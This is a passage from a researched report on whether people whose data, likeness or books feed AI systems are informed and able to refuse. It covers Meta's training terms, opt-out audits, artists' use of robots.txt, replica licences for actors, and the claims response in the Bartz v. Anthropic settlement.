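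A later change shows that a notice almost nobody reads can still prompt people to act. In autumn 2026 Meta rewrote its terms for business accounts to let it use content from websites connected to those accounts for purposes that included AI training. The journalism site Nieman Lab found the change deep in the commercial terms and published an article about it. After protests from journalists, artists and small businesses, Meta postponed the change and deleted the word "train". *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reports that a Norwegian court suspended the terms in a case supported by 180 media companies, Britain's competition authority said it would investigate, and Meta put the whole update on hold in early November.

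A few journalists read the terms and told the public about them, and publishers used their lawyers to challenge them. Publicity alone doesn't explain the result, since most German users had heard of the 2025 plan and it still went ahead. A court sided with the publishers but not with the consumer organisation.

### Audits of the opt-outs

A member who reads a notice and wants to opt out still has to find out how. King, Klyman and colleagues (*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, 2025) read 28 policies, help pages and similar documents from six American chatbot developers to see what happens to users' conversations. Most of the documents date from May 2025.

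| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently, going by a notice in the chatbot itself | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Yes, after changing from opt-in in 2025 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Not clearly stated |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies train on chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its written policies don't mention AI training. King and colleagues' summary table lists an opt-out for Google, but in the text they report finding no clear way to opt out. Ordinary users are unlikely to work this out from the documents if researchers who study privacy policies can't.

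It is hard to find out how developers use chats, partly because the information is scattered. OpenAI covered its use of chats in at least six documents, and most developers put important details in secondary policies or help pages. A user could read all of a company's main privacy policy and still not learn whether the company trains on their conversations.

Business customers get better treatment. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on organisations' data unless they opt in. Companies can evidently run a chatbot service without training on every customer's conversations, and they agree not to train on those of customers who can insist.

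For *Good Luck Opting Out*, Kraczon and Sherman (2026) read about and tried to use opt-outs at 38 companies, including data brokers, social networks, dating apps and AI developers. Both work with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. Each separately visited every website in a clean browser session, looked for the opt-out and followed it until just before the final click.

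The results for the 38 companies concern opting out of the sale and sharing of personal data, which people have a right to do in many American states. For most of the companies, this is only indirect evidence because the results do not concern AI training as such. Five of the entries are AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Google for its Gemini models and Meta for its Llama models. These five did worse than the rest.

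| Obstacle | All 38 entries | The five AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| No clear link to the opt-out from the homepage | At least 15 | 5 |
| No clear link from the privacy policy | At least 17 | 4 |
| Several separate forms for a full opt-out | At least 15 | 4 |
| Logging in or paying before opting out | At least 11 | 4 |

Google and Meta each appear twice in the list, once as social media companies and once as AI developers, so the 38 entries cover 36 companies. Counting log-in requirements against companies is also a little harsh, because many state laws let a company ask existing users to log in first, and a setting about someone's own chats has to be in an account.

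OpenAI's form offers much less than its name suggests. Kraczon and Sherman found that it let people "remove personal information from ChatGPT responses" but gave them no specific way to opt out of sale or sharing. They add that OpenAI does not plainly tell people that it may already have collected their information from the web for training, and that it will not remove that information from its systems even if it filters ChatGPT's answers. Someone who uses the form may see their name disappear from those answers and reasonably conclude that OpenAI has deleted the data.

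This form is separate from the OpenAI opt-out that King and colleagues report, which covers a user's own chats. A person could use both and still have old posts in the training data if a crawler had copied them from a public website. Kraczon and Sherman stopped before submitting any requests, so their audit can't show whether companies carry them out.

Social networks vary more in how many steps it takes to opt out. Surfshark sells privacy software, so it benefits if people find opting out difficult. Its *AI training on social media* (2026) gives the following counts of the clicks, entries and switches each app required in May 2026.

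| Platform | Actions needed to opt out |
|---|---|
| TikTok | 19 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 8 |
| Snapchat, LinkedIn, X and Pinterest | 3 to 5 |
| Reddit | No opt-out |

The other two platforms Surfshark examined were Discord, which states that it does not use members' data for AI training, and Kwai, whose practices were unclear. Anyone with a phone could check the count, so Surfshark's interest as a vendor is not a serious problem here.

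The number of actions an opt-out takes is only a rough guide to how many people give up. If 5% of people gave up at each action (an invented figure), 81% would get through four actions, 66% through eight and 38% through 19. But the rate probably varies between actions, and finding the right page must stop far more people than the click that follows. Meta's "three clicks" and Surfshark's count of eight actions for Meta may both be accurate, because Meta counts from a link in a notice and Surfshark counts from the app. People who open the notice have a much shorter path than people who read about the training elsewhere and go looking for the opt-out.

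Surfshark also found that people in any country could submit Meta's forms, though Meta only has to comply where the law requires it. Five months later, Cole could not submit one from an American account. Meta may have changed the form in between, or may check where someone opened the account.

These audits found that some opt-outs are hard to find or do less than they appear to. Because they examined the opt-out processes rather than users' behavior, they don't show how many of a company's users would have opted out without these problems.

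### Artists and robots.txt

Illustrators and other visual artists have no right to a notice like Meta's. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 203 artists who share work online. Of these, 119 (59%) had never heard of robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

The artists then read an explanation, and 113 of the 119 gained a basic understanding, a much better result than in most experiments on privacy notices. The explanation was short, its subject mattered to the artists' income, and they were paid to read it. Of those who understood, 75% thought they would probably use the file.

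More than 97% of all the artists wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but only 47% were interested in robots.txt or already using it. Among those who had just learned about the file, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why a company that ignores copyright would heed "a polite notice on a website".

The survey probably overstates how strongly artists in general feel. Liu and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, and 71% of the artists who had taken steps against AI used Glaze, a tool for protecting artwork that one of the survey's authors helped create. Artists who have never thought about AI crawlers are unlikely to have been in those networks, so the share of all artists who have heard of robots.txt is probably even lower.

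Of the 38 artists who had their own websites and had heard of robots.txt before the survey, 27 had not used it. Their most common reason was that they didn't know how. Nine had no control over the file.

Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. More than 78% used one of eight hosting services, most of which gave artists little or no control over AI training opt-outs.

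| Host | What the artist can do | Sites that refuse AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| ArtStation | Nothing | 0% |
| Wix, paid version | Edit the file | 0% |
| Squarespace | Turn on a ready-made refusal | 17% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing, because the host refuses for everyone | 100% |

Squarespace is the most useful case because it gives artists a single button, much like LinkedIn's switch. Only 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned it on, far below the 75% of survey respondents who thought they would use robots.txt. However, the two groups were different people, and the survey respondents had just read an explanation. Many Squarespace artists may not know that the button exists.

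The button's label is also misleading. It says "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the button only adds ten crawlers to the site's robots.txt file, which they can ignore. An artist who trusts the label has no reason to look for stronger protection.

Carbonmade's default robots.txt file disallowed the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl, so artists it hosted who had never heard of robots.txt had the same protection as those who understood it. Common Crawl is a non-profit whose copies of the web are often used as training data. Hosts and other intermediaries often decide the refusal signals for sites elsewhere too.

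### Whether crawlers honour refusals

Most artists in the survey expected companies to ignore a refusal. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers would obey one by setting up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed all of them, and recording visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed the file, including the ones that collect training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file and copied the pages anyway. The ninth, an OpenAI crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file, though it obeyed in a separate test.

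Crawlers for chatbot add-ons, which fetch a page when a user asks for it, were much less likely to obey the file. Liu and colleagues prompted 23 of them to visit the test sites. Only one read the file and obeyed it, and twenty never read it.

The artists were therefore too pessimistic about the large companies' training crawlers, at least in that period. But the test covers only the crawlers that visited, and it ended in early 2025. It also can't detect a company that gets the same pictures from someone else's copy.

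A website can block crawlers outright instead of asking them to leave, but blocking Google's crawler also removes the site from Google's search results, because Google uses the same crawler for search and AI training. A site can stay in search and refuse training only by asking Google not to train on its content, which it does by disallowing Google-Extended in its robots.txt file. An illustrator who needs clients to find their work therefore has to rely on Google honoring that request.

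Large publishers have bargaining power that no individual artist in the survey has. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular websites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler, and many of them belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI. Refusing access gave these publishers leverage because OpenAI wanted their content enough to pay for it.

Refusals also take forms that crawlers don't look for, such as copyright notices, watermarks and terms of service. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, searched for these in DataComp, a widely used training dataset of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text. They estimate that at least 122 million samples carry a copyright notice and that 9 to 13% (1.2 to 1.7 billion) contain watermarks. Of the samples from the 50 websites that contributed most, 60% came from sites whose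 terms prohibit scraping.

Not all of these notices are objections to AI training. A copyright notice asserts ownership without mentioning AI training, and a photographer may add a watermark only to get credit. A website's terms express its operator's wishes, which the people who uploaded the pictures may not share. Terms that prohibit scraping are the clearest refusals, and they did not keep the images out. Lee and colleagues also found that existing tools detect watermarks poorly, so a company that wanted to respect them would struggle to do so at this scale.

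### Where each group drops out

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers and proposed a ladder of three steps: being informed, consenting, and having some control over the outcome. They argue that each step requires the ones before it. That may be true of meaningful choice, but Carbonmade's artists had some protection without any of the three. For people who do have to go through these steps, the evidence suggests that the weak step differs from group to group.

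| Group | Weakest step | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's users in Germany | Probably acting on what they knew | At least 39% had heard and did not want it |
| Meta's users in the United States | Ability to act | Meta's objection form rejected an American account |
| Chatbot users | Understanding, then finding the setting | Scattered policies and poorly linked opt-outs |
| Artists | Reach, then ability to act | 59% had not heard of robots.txt, and few hosts let them change it |
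| People whose images are already in a dataset | Having the refusal honoured | Images from sites that prohibit scraping |

The 39% in the table is a lower bound calculated from the Gallup figures. Gallup found that 66% of users did not want Meta's plan and 27% had not heard of it. Even if everyone who had not heard of the plan was unwilling, 39% of users had heard of it and did not want it. A perfect notice could have reached at most another 27%. So if fewer than 12% of users filed an objection, most of the unwilling users who did not object had already heard of the plan.

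Some of those users learned of the training too late to protect their old posts, and others disliked it only mildly. The wording of the notice made little difference to either group. An earlier reminder might have helped the first group. A consent button would have excluded from training everyone who did nothing, including the 27% who didn't care.

Better information would do more good for artists, since a few sentences were enough for almost all who read them. But an explanation would help only artists whose host offers a setting. An ArtStation user who received the same message would have to move their portfolio to another site to use the right it describes.

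## Reports from people who licensed a digital replica

Replica licences are private contracts, so they are harder to study than a platform's public opt-out page. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of what performers understand when they read a licence, or of whether a clearer clause changes what they sign. The evidence comes mainly from people who signed a licence and later talked about it to a journalist, a researcher or a lawyer.

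The nearest experiment, *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs and then quizzed them. The best design included a timed recap on slides, and 41.7% of the parents who saw it passed at the first attempt. When a low score had no consequences, 97.3% of the parents who did not pass still consented.

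### Three actors and their avatars

AI marketing companies sell videos presented by avatars of real people. An actor spends about half a day in front of a green screen, and customers then pick a face and type a script for the video. AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025) describes three people who made such a deal.

| Actor | Fee | Length | Limits on use | What the avatar did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
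| Adam Coy | $1,000 | One year | No pornography, alcohol or tobacco | Claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters |
| Simon Lee | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Posed as a doctor and promoted doubtful cures |
| Connor Yeates | €4,600 | Three years | Not reported | Promoted the president of Burkina Faso |

Coy, an actor and director in New York, licensed his face and voice to the company MCM in October 2024. A few months later, his partner's mother came across the prophecies. The contract banned only the three subjects in the table, so the prophecies did not breach it. Coy had expected to become an animated character and found the result "surreal", but he still called the fee "decent money for little work".

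Lee, a South Korean, saw his avatar on TikTok and Instagram presented as a surgeon or gynaecologist, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. He told AFP that his contract prevented him from getting the videos removed. He would have accepted a "nice advertisement", so he objected to the scam rather than to having an avatar.

Yeates, a British actor and model, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed with Synthesia, one of the largest avatar companies. In 2022 he discovered that his avatar was praising a president who had taken power in a coup. Synthesia told AFP that it had missed a few such videos in moderation, partly because of a gap in how it handled polarising content, and that it had since introduced new procedures.

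Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer, told AFP that clients she had worked with "didn't fully understand what they were agreeing to at the time". That fits Coy's surprise. But she did not say how many clients she meant, and people whose deals went well have less reason to see a lawyer.

These cases show how a licence can go wrong. Coy's contract allowed everything it didn't ban, Lee's gave him no way out, and Yeates depended on the company's own checks. AFP had no count of everyone who has sold an avatar, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Satisfied sellers seldom call a reporter, which makes regret look more common than it is. But Coy learned of his videos by luck, and some problems may go unreported because other actors never find theirs.

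*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) classifies the risks of synthetic voices using 569 recorded incidents, 1,067 reports from individuals and 2,221 Reddit discussions. Such reports are a good way to find kinds of harm, but even a large number of them reveals little about the share of licences that lead to harm.

### What British performers know about their contracts

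A survey comes closer to measuring frequency. In February and March 2024, University of Glasgow researchers received 2,469 responses from members of BECS, which collects royalties for British performers. BECS paid for the work but did not control the analysis. *UK Audiovisual Performers* (2024) gives the following answers for the full sample, though not everyone answered every question.

| Answer | Performers | Share |
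|---|---|---|
| A producer had asked for images or audio that could be used for a replica | 287 | 16% |
| Of those, the producer also asked them to sign a consent | 176 | 61% |
| Of those, the consent went beyond the one production | 59 | 34% |
| Little confidence that they understood the fees and rights in their contracts | 940 | 62% |
| Took legal or professional advice before signing a contract in the past five years | 425 | 23% |

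Another 95 performers had handed over material, or at least been asked for it, without anyone asking them to sign a consent. Some of them may already have agreed to a replica in their main contract. One performer said they had certainly signed AI clauses in the past year and "just won't have understood the language around it".

The 62% is based on performers' ratings of their own understanding, which the survey did not test. They rated their understanding of whole contracts, not of AI clauses specifically. The figure also casts doubt on another row of the table, which relies on performers' own reports of whether their consent was limited to one production. If most performers are unsure what rights they grant, some of the 113 who thought their consent was limited may be wrong.

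Few performers had the kind of help that counts under section 927, California's replica statute. Only 79 people, about 4%, had consulted a lawyer about a contract. Although 77% had had an agent in the past five years, an agent who isn't a lawyer does not meet the statute's condition on representation. Most of the sample did, however, work mainly under the agreements of Equity, the performers' union.

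The sample also contains few people as young as Coy, who was 29. Among those who spent most of their working time performing and reported both age and earnings, 57% were at least 55 and 5% were under 35. The question about replicas mentioned only "producers", so someone who sold an avatar to a marketing platform may have answered no. The survey probably understates how often young performers receive such offers. It is also almost three years old.

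*Behind the Scenes*, the companion report by Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues, adds ten interviews. Many of the performers rarely looked at anything in a contract beyond the initial fee, because they left the rest to their agents. A major production exploited this habit by handing an actor a new contract early in the morning, as the actor arrived on set, and falsely suggesting that the agent had already reviewed it. One clause gave the production the actor's likeness in perpetuity for any future production. Plain wording in the contract would have helped the actor little at that hour, with a crew waiting.

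Ehlinger and colleagues doubt that performers who face take-it-or-leave-it contracts would benefit from knowing more about their rights. Their survey gives some reason for more optimism. Of the 859 performers who had tried to change a contract, personally or through an agent, 88% had succeeded at least once, and 104 had tried to negotiate an AI clause. But the 88% covers every kind of term, by far the most common being the initial fee, and people tend to ask for changes they expect to get. We don't know how many of the 104 got the AI clause they wanted.

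### Hidden clauses and endless licences

Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*. One described an audiobook contract in which "Exhibit A", an attachment that the publisher signed and the actor never saw, allowed voice replication.

Another actor's contract for a video game included a "No-AI" clause, but the game's developers never saw it and the actor's voice was later synthesised anyway. A restriction has to reach whoever makes the replica, which may be easier to arrange with software than with people. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, gave five AI systems pictures of one consenting person and a record of what that person had licensed. When Ren also stated the rule that every use needs a valid licence, the systems approved none of 540 requests that lacked one.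 Without the rule, they went along with 12 of 75 unlicensed requests, even though they had the record. This was a small pilot with short, clear records, and real contracts are vaguer.

Malchiodi warned mainly about clauses that are perpetual (the licence never ends) and irrevocable (the performer can't withdraw it). One of the voice actors recorded the original male voice of a large technology company's assistant. He signed without a lawyer, and the contract covered "any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company had rented his voice to other firms. It was used in commercials, explainer videos and a video game, and he received no additional pay. He has since renegotiated, but says the original deal still keeps his rate down.

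His case shows why perpetual licences are hard to explain in a notice. Nobody could have described those uses to him in detail, because the company may not have planned them yet. From the clause, he would have learned only that he was giving up control of any later uses.

Contestants on the television show *America's Got Talent* sign away their publicity rights in perpetuity, including for media not yet invented, according to Mundy-Jackson's *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*. Mundy-Jackson argues that a perpetual licence to make deepfakes of someone gives away part of their personhood as well as a commercial asset, and that courts should refuse to enforce one unless legislators say otherwise. The argument is strong for a contestant who signed a standard release to get on stage, but weaker for a retiring star who wants to sell a lifelong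 licence for a large sum, since a company will pay less for a licence that courts won't enforce.

A shorter licence would not have prevented the problems in the AFP cases. Coy's lasted only a year, and his avatar was predicting disasters within months.

### The voice actors and Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are suing Lovo, which sold an AI voice generator. Lovo's staff hired them in 2019 and 2020 through Fiverr, a website for freelance work, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Lehrman and Sage asked how the company would use their recordings, and they say it lied to them.

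*AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (Tushnet, 2025) summarises the two actors' allegations. A Lovo employee told Lehrman that the recordings were for "research purposes only" and, when he asked for a guarantee, that the scripts would not be used for anything else. Sage was told that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors allege that it then sold clones of their voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast.

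In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let the actors pursue claims that Lovo had breached their contracts and used their voices commercially without consent. They had plausibly claimed a breach, and Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the messages on Fiverr supported the contract claim. Their fraud claim failed, partly because it repeated the contract claim. They also could not use New York's consumer protection law against the false assurances, because they had been selling to Lovo, not buying from it. That claim survived only for what Lovo had told its subscribers about their rights to use the voices.

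The case has since stopped. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the company filed for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, on 27 May. The filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the judge stayed the case the next day, shortly before a hearing on Lovo's latest motion to dismiss. There seem to be no later reports of the case resuming. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, and the liabilities estimate is too small to include much for the actors' claims. No court has decided whether the actors' account is true.

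### Testing the disclosure rule on these contracts

Under California and New York law, a replica clause should now include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, at least when the performer has no lawyer or union. Coy and the Lovo actors signed before either law took effect, so the answers below about whether the rule would have helped them are inferred from the statutes, not from evidence of how it has worked.

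If Coy signed the same contract today without a lawyer or a union, the company could argue that the rule doesn't apply, because it covers only replicas that replace work the person would otherwise have done in person. A customer who types a prophecy into a cheap video tool would probably never have hired Coy. He could answer that actors speak scripts to camera for a living.

If the rule does apply, a list of three banned subjects does not describe the intended uses, so Coy would win on that point unless the contract described them elsewhere. But a clause without a description is still valid if the uses fit the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording. The company could argue that prophecies fit a contract that permits everything except three subjects, and that it filmed Coy so that his avatar could say anything. Based on the wording of the statutes, the clause might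 fail, but Coy could not count on it.

The company could also fix the problem with one sentence saying that the avatar will be a realistic copy of Coy that presents customers' scripts in marketing, information and entertainment videos. A court might well accept that as reasonably specific. If Coy had read it, he would have learned that he was not going to be a cartoon, but the sentence would still have allowed the prophecies. A right to approve scripts would have protected him, but neither law requires a company to offer one.

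Lee's case would probably have the same outcome. "Advertisements for health products" is a specific and accurate description that covers the lemon balm tea. The rule is about the kinds of use, so a description can satisfy it without any promise that the advertisements will be honest.

The statutes offer very little to a performer who needs the fee. Yeates told *The Guardian* that he did not have rich parents and needed the money. Coy said he might have weighed the ethics of the deal if he had been more successful. Both would have learned more about the deal from a better description, but it would not have given them another source of income.

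Lehrman and Sage were given a specific description of the use, but by their account it was false. Neither statute requires the description to be true. By their account, they also hadn't agreed to any replica clause that a court could strike out. The written assurances did give them evidence that Lovo had gone beyond the agreed use, which is a good reason to require companies to put the purpose in writing. But that evidence helped only after the actors had discovered the clones, found lawyers and sued, and by then Lovo had little money left to pay them.

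## A court notice that most authors and publishers answered

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had copied in the same way as theirs. A court notice then invited hundreds of thousands of authors and publishers to collect about $3,000 for each eligible book, and they filed claims for more than nine in ten of those books.

### The suit and the four options

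In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without the owner's permission, but left the claims over the pirated copies for trial. The Authors Guild's guide for writers, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, explains that the class (the group the three writers represented) sued only over the piracy.

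Anthropic settled that August, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. It stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on them. The settlement therefore pays for past copying but gives authors no way to keep a book out of future training.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* gave recipients four options:

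- Claim. The owner gets a share of the money and gives up the right to sue over the downloading.
- Opt out. The owner keeps the right to sue, but the book leaves the settlement for every co-owner too.
- Object. The owner asks the court to reject the settlement, but is still bound if the court approves it.
- Do nothing. If a co-owner claims, the owner may still get paid. If nobody acts, the owner loses both the money and the right to sue.

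The notice is more complicated than LinkedIn's switch. It has 51 questions and answers, and the 34th is for readers confused by being told both that they must file a claim to get money and that they may get money without filing one.

### Finding the owners

Anthropic had no list of the people whose books it had copied, so the lawyers for the class had to make one. They compared Anthropic's files with US Copyright Office records and databases of ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books. Their list covered 482,460 works, and anyone could search it online by author, title or publisher.

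The next step was to find addresses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists the sources, including the Authors Guild, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, Amazon and web searches. The settlement administrator, JND, then wrote to 594,945 people and organisations by post and email, sent reminders and bought online advertising. The notices included a code that filled in part of the claim form.

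Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed in March, lists 15 industry groups and agencies that also publicized the settlement, including the Association of American Publishers and Sisters in Crime. The class's lawyers ran a phone line and an inbox for questions. JND expected its work to cost about $15 million, or roughly $25 per addressee.

Notices to 506,194 addressees, 85% of the total, did not come back as undeliverable. The court pointed out that these addressees accounted for 99.5% of the listed works. The share of works is higher because a work counts as covered if at least one of its owners is reachable. Nobody seems to have measured how many people read the notice.

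### How the claims came in

ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reported the first count at the end of October 2025. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Tracker* gives the figures for mid-January, and *Nearly All Works Claimed in Anthropic Suit* (Hershberger, 2026) gives those for the 30 March deadline. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) gives the final count. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

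| Date | Claims | Works claimed | Share of the list | New works per new claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | Not reported | 58,788 | 12.2% | |
| 14 January 2026 | 56,798 | 161,691 | 33.5% | 2.8 |
| 19 March 2026 | 99,450 | 264,809 | 54.9% | 2.4 |
| After the 30 March deadline | 119,876 | 440,490 | 91.3% | 8.6 |
| Final count, September 2026 | Not reported | 449,731 | 93.2% | |

The usual comparison is with *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, it found a median claims rate of 9% and a weighted mean of 4% across 149 consumer settlements. LexBlog reports that the median claims rate was 16% for mailed packets and 3% for email.

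The 93% is the share of books that somebody claimed, so it isn't directly comparable with those consumer rates, which are shares of people. The nearest equivalent for *Bartz* is 119,876 claims from 506,194 addressees, or 24%. That figure is rough, because some addressees owned no rights in a listed book and some owners may have filed more than one claim. It is still well above the usual rate, though about three quarters of the people JND reached apparently did not file.

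### The surge before the deadline

Much of the difference between 24% and 93% arose in the last eleven days, when the number of claims grew by 21% and the number of claimed works grew by 66%. If the late claims had each added as many new works, on average, as the earlier ones, claims would have covered only about two thirds of the works on the list.

Large publishers probably explain the jump in works. In their March filing, the lawyers wrote that they still expected some of the largest class members to claim. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions the Guild's "aggressive push" to remind authors before the deadline. That push may well have produced many of the 20,426 late claims, but individual authors seldom own the rights to enough books to account for the jump.

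There seems to be no public breakdown of claims by authors and publishers. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026), the share of authors and publishers who responded is unknown, and probably lower than 91.3%, because some large publishers hold rights in tens of thousands of works. For a sense of scale, EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) puts Bloomsbury's first payment at about $9.3 million. That would cover about 4,200 works if Bloomsbury received the whole first instalment for each, or about 8,400 if it received half.

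The settlement pays every identified owner of a claimed work, including those who never filed, so an author who ignored the notice could still be paid if the publisher filed a claim. Penguin Random House nonetheless told its authors that it could not file for them and that they needed to file to guarantee payment. This was sensible advice, since a claim also let authors state what share they thought they were owed.

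### What authors understood

The best evidence on understanding is a small survey of authors that the Textbook & Academic Authors Association ran in December 2025 and early January 2026, soon after the notices went out. *TAA Shares Results of Survey Seeking Authors' Experiences Filing Claims* (2026) reports that 31 of 60 respondents had filed claims and 29 had not. Eight were unsure how to complete the form, and ten could not reach their co-authors. Several wrote that they would not have known about the case without the association.

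These authors were probably better informed than most, because they belonged to an active association or at least followed it. Some still had basic questions, such as whether to claim 50% or 100% of the award, and others asked how to find out what their publisher was claiming. They knew that money was available, which was enough to act on, but not how much of it was theirs.

The second point matters because a wrong percentage can cost an author most of the award. By default, the author and publisher of a trade or university press book each get half. Textbooks have no default, and one author told the court that the publisher Elsevier wanted 88% for one of his books. When the administrator sent claimants a summary of the proposed splits in September, many found mistakes. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a post on a blog that warns writers about bad deals, reports widespread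 errors in publishers' claims. Claimants originally had 30 days to dispute a split, later extended to 60.

Very few owners opted out, although other firms had campaigned for people to leave and sue separately. The court counted 350 valid requests, covering 1,802 works. Some objectors argued that the notice steered people towards claiming. One of them, Chinonto Chakanga, pointed out that Judge Alsup had ordered changes to an early draft for this reason. The court rejected the objection, saying that it had reviewed the wording several times and that the notice stated the possible damages, from $200 to $150,000 a work. The low number of opt-outs doesn't show whether the notice steered people, since a well-informed author could easily prefer a certain $3,000 to the cost and risk of a lawsuit.

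Laura Esquivel, the Mexican author of *Like Water for Chocolate*, wanted to opt out. She told the court that she received the notice on 3 March, three weeks after the deadline, and that she reads Spanish but got no Spanish version. The notice had one sentence in Spanish, giving a phone number and a website for a translation, but this could not help someone who received the notice after the deadline.

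### Payments so far

The court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, and no class member appealed in time. Class Counsel calculated a first payment of $2,203.56 per work after fees and expenses. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, this is about 70% of the full award, and the administrator expected to start paying in the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* on 28 November that authors were receiving the money. An author who shares equally with a publisher gets about $1,100 per book from this payment.

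Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest. It had until September 2027 to pay, but Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's stock market listing in November made the money due within 30 days. Owners who still disagree about how to split the payment for a work have to wait for a later round.

### Why the response was so high

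Writer Beware attributes the strong response to an unusually large payout, heavy publicity, and outreach by authors' groups and others. Nobody compared these owners with owners who got a different notice or none, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. But other evidence on notices helps to rank them.

Money is probably the main reason most authors and publishers answered the notice. Filing a claim takes longer than pressing Squarespace's button against AI crawlers, which only 17% of artists had turned on. But a claim leads to a cheque, while the button's benefit is uncertain and invisible. Platforms can't easily add a similar incentive to their notices about AI training, because members who object only prevent a use they dislike.

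The court notice needed the right addresses, but they can't explain the difference in response between it and platform notices, since LinkedIn and Meta can already reach every member. For the illustrator with a personal website, a notice sent to the right address would be a large improvement.

The deadline probably helped too. Authors who kept putting off the form had to decide by 30 March, and ten of the textbook authors who had not filed said they hadn't got around to it. Large publishers may have filed late because checking thousands of contracts takes time. Deadlines did not work for everyone, as Esquivel's case shows. Meta's deadline in Germany was less useful to members, because they could no longer protect old posts after it passed and got no reward for acting in time.

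The associations helped spread the word early. JND was still sending notices until late November, and owners had claimed the first 58,788 works before it finished. Many of those owners must have heard about the case from the press, an association or a colleague.

The settlement was also designed to pay all the owners when one of them claims, so not everyone had to act. Lieff Cabraser (2025), one of the two firms that led the case, listed a high claims rate among the plan's goals. This design spread the money effectively, but it makes the 93% a poor measure of how well the notice informed people. The FTC report found that few people file claims but most cash a cheque that arrives without one, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2019) concluded from it that settlements should pay people directly wherever possible.

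### Books outside the settlement

Anthropic reportedly downloaded about seven million copies of books, and only about 500,000 titles qualified. Many of the copies were duplicates, so more than 7% of the distinct books must have qualified, but nobody has published the exact share. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and a registration with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

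Many authors failed these conditions through no fault of their own. Some publishers had promised to register books but never did, and the Authors Guild praises Macmillan for offering to pay its authors what they lost as a result. Foreign authors often had no reason to register in the United States. According to Authors Alliance (2026), law professor Lea Bishop objected that the class might leave out more than two million foreign works. The court overruled such objections because the class included only the listed works.

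Victoria Pinder's books qualified, but she had registered more than 40 self-published novels together. The settlement counts each registration as one work, so she gets one share, while an author who had registered 40 novels separately would get 40.

A better notice would not have helped the excluded authors, who had nothing to claim. The registration rule also helps explain why the notice worked so well for everyone else. Registered books with ISBNs have a recorded title and usually a known publisher, so the lawyers could trace their owners. Drawings on a personal website have no ISBN, and probably few illustrators register them. A similar settlement over pictures would have to search for millions of unrecorded owners or leave most of them out.

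## Defaults that decide for people who do nothing

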